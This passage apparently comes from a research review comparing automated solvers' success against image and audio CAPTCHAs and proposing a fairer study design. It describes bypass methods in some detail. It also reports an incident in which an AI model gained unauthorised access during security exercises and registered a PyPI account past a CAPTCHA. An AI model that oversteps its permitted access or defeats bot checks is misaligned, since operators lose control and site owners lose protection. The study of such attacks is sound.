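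A person working under the same conditions needed 3.50 challenges on average. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only one person took part, but the result shows that reCAPTCHA often asks for several challenges even when the answers are good. Google's risk analysis also strongly affected the results. In an earlier experiment, the program passed about 20 times, then met roughly 200 challenges in a row without getting through. The "100%" therefore reflects conditions that Google's risk analysis tolerated, as well as the program's ability to recognise objects.

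These solvers had to learn a fixed list of objects in advance. Teoh and colleagues built a more general program, Halligan, around a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. Halligan converts the instruction into a goal and the picture into a set of possible moves, then searches for the move that best meets the goal. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges from 26 kinds of visual CAPTCHA. Over 30 days, it also solved 70.6% of new challenges bound for paid human solvers.

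*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) combined a fast recogniser, which labels each square in about four milliseconds, with a slower vision-language model that takes over when the recogniser has low confidence. Together they labelled 85.4% of single squares correctly across 16 kinds of object. The recogniser then learns from the slower model's answers. Training on ten pictures of taxis, about as many as two challenges provide, raised its success at finding them from zero to 96%. Boats were harder because they vary more in appearance, and the recogniser still missed about half of them after training on all the available pictures.

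Salman and Bicakci also tested the image equivalent of adversarial audio, pictures altered to mislead the fast recogniser. The alterations cut its accuracy from 83% to zero, but the vision-language model still labelled 75% of the pictures correctly. Training the fast recogniser on those labels brought its accuracy back to 65%. Pictures altered to mislead one model can therefore still be solved by another, as can recordings altered to mislead one speech recogniser.

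Sivakorn and Gottlieb showed that an attack now needs little equipment. They used two free models on a laptop without a dedicated graphics processor and did no training. Their program passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions.

### Image tasks that still cause trouble

Some recent evidence seems to point the other way. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. A misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an account at PyPI, a public library of Python software, and encountered a CAPTCHA.

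Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that the CAPTCHA stumped the model. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, wrote that similar models couldn't solve CAPTCHAs efficiently. According to the account Schneier quotes, the model had to find the shape that didn't match the others in the puzzle that expired. It kept returning to the same pictures and reconsidering its conclusions.

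The headline claim is too strong, because the model did eventually register an account, according to Anthropic's report. Time seems to have been a large part of the problem. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model learned to pass the visual tests but at first took too long. Sivakorn and Gottlieb saw something similar with Claude Sonnet 5, which needed an average of 38 seconds for nine photographs and 84 seconds for sixteen squares. Every failure they observed on live challenges came from exceeding the two-minute limit. A deadline is still a weak defence, since their free models took less than a second per challenge.

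Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed all 48 levels of a browser game of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. This reported success and the other model's prolonged difficulty are single cases, so they don't provide a success rate.

Larger tests show that models still make mistakes when they look at pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. But the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If visual perception caused the same share of their errors, it would make only about 2% of all their answers wrong, which would be an excellent error rate for a CAPTCHA solver.

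*Humanity's First Exam* reports that in 40% of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A website that allows one wrong square might accept some of these answers.

Models do poorly on some harder visual tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), their accuracy at counting things in images ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and no model gave a correct answer to 62% of the counting questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) traced 53% of models' failures on its visual puzzles to perception and only 5% to reasoning. However, in *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people on every category of spatial question about real photographs, although people did better than the standard models on simulated scenes. The people and the models answered different sets of questions.

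The best audio model failed more than 93% of the time on the difficult recordings in *Moravec's Paradox*, about as bad as the worst counting results. These findings therefore don't show that sight is harder for a program than hearing. With enough effort, a designer can find pictures or sounds that current models handle badly, but it is much harder to turn them into a test that most people pass and a website can generate in large numbers.

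### Why published rates can't be ranked

The percentages for image solvers don't even measure the same thing:

| Study | Target | Published rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossen and Hei | hCaptcha | 95.93% | Challenges |
| Plesner and colleagues | reCAPTCHA | 100% | Runs of one or more challenges |
| Teoh and colleagues | 26 kinds of visual CAPTCHA | 60.7% | Challenges |
| Salman and Bicakci | reCAPTCHA | 85.4% | Single squares |
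| Sivakorn and Gottlieb | reCAPTCHA | 92.6% | Sessions of up to 20 challenges |

Ranking these results from best to worst would be meaningless. If all nine squares had to be right and errors were independent, Salman and Bicakci's 85.4% accuracy per square would become 24% for a whole challenge. That probably underestimates the success rate in real use, because their program had to choose among 16 labels, while a visitor only has to decide whether a square contains the requested object.

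Success rates vary widely even within Sivakorn and Gottlieb's study. On stored challenges, their free models got 58% of the nine-photograph kind and 43.5% of the sixteen-square kind exactly right. On the live service, they passed 92.6% of sessions, but those sessions contained 2,931 challenges and only 463 passes, or about one pass for every six challenges. The researchers attribute the high session rate to reCAPTCHA accepting some imperfect answers. Repeated attempts must also have helped, since even successful sessions took 4.8 challenges on average.

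Audio can look weaker or stronger than images, depending on which CAPTCHA schemes are compared. Halligan solved 60.7% of visual challenges, which covered 26 kinds of puzzle used on websites. The best audio language model in Ding and colleagues' study passed 97% of Google's recordings, which makes audio look much weaker, but the best solver passed only 3% of Bao and colleagues' paired listening tests. The first comparison uses audio from only one service, and the second uses an experimental design that nobody has yet attacked with a trained solver.

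The attackers also differed in how much labelled data they had, from none to thousands of examples, and in whether they faced Google's risk analysis or worked on stored files, where a wrong answer had no consequences. Solvers and challenges have both changed since 2021, so a success rate from that year may not apply now.

Comparing audio and images on a single service removes some of these differences. On Google's image challenges, people seem to be well ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with divided photographs and about level with it on separate ones. On Google's recordings, the best solver beat individual listeners by at least 23 percentage points. This suggests, but only tentatively, that audio is still weaker than images on reCAPTCHA, because the figures come from different studies with different marking rules and the audio result is based on 30 recordings.

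The difference is now small for an attacker, because even at a 50.5% success rate a program needs only about two attempts per correct answer. Both versions' success rates are far above the 1% and 5% standards. Removing the audio would have eliminated the easiest method of attack when programs could solve few of the images, but now it would exclude blind visitors and leave an image challenge that programs can also solve.

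### A comparison that would settle it

A fair test of whether audio is still weaker would use image and audio challenges from the same service, collected in the same week. It would run on stored copies so that risk analysis couldn't affect the result, and it would mark every answer by the service's own rules. Each solver would have the same time limit and one attempt per challenge.

The solvers should include a general model that accepts both images and audio, so that a difference in results couldn't come from using a better model for one of them. They should also include the best specialised program for each kind of challenge, trained with the same amount of human labelling. Otherwise the test would repeat the mistake of judging eBay's recordings by Sphinx alone.

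People who can see and hear would attempt both kinds of challenge, so that researchers could compare each person's results directly. Blind participants would form a separate group and attempt the audio challenges with their own screen readers, because they depend on the audio version. A study needs about 430 challenges of each kind to reliably distinguish a 90% success rate from a 95% one, whereas Ding and colleagues' trial used 30 recordings per scheme.

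Testing only today's versions would show which one is weaker now, but not whether sound is a worse basis for a CAPTCHA than pictures. For that, the researchers would have to vary the difficulty. As in the two-curve argument, let *b* be the lowest difficulty at which the best solver's success rate falls to 1%, and *H* the human success rate. The quantity to measure is

*H*_image(*b*_image) − *H*_audio(*b*_audio).

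A large positive difference would mean that images still give people more of an advantage than audio does when both tests are equally hard for programs. A difference near zero could mean that the gap has closed, but it could also mean that any version of either test hard enough to stop programs also stops almost all people, so researchers would also need to report both human success rates.
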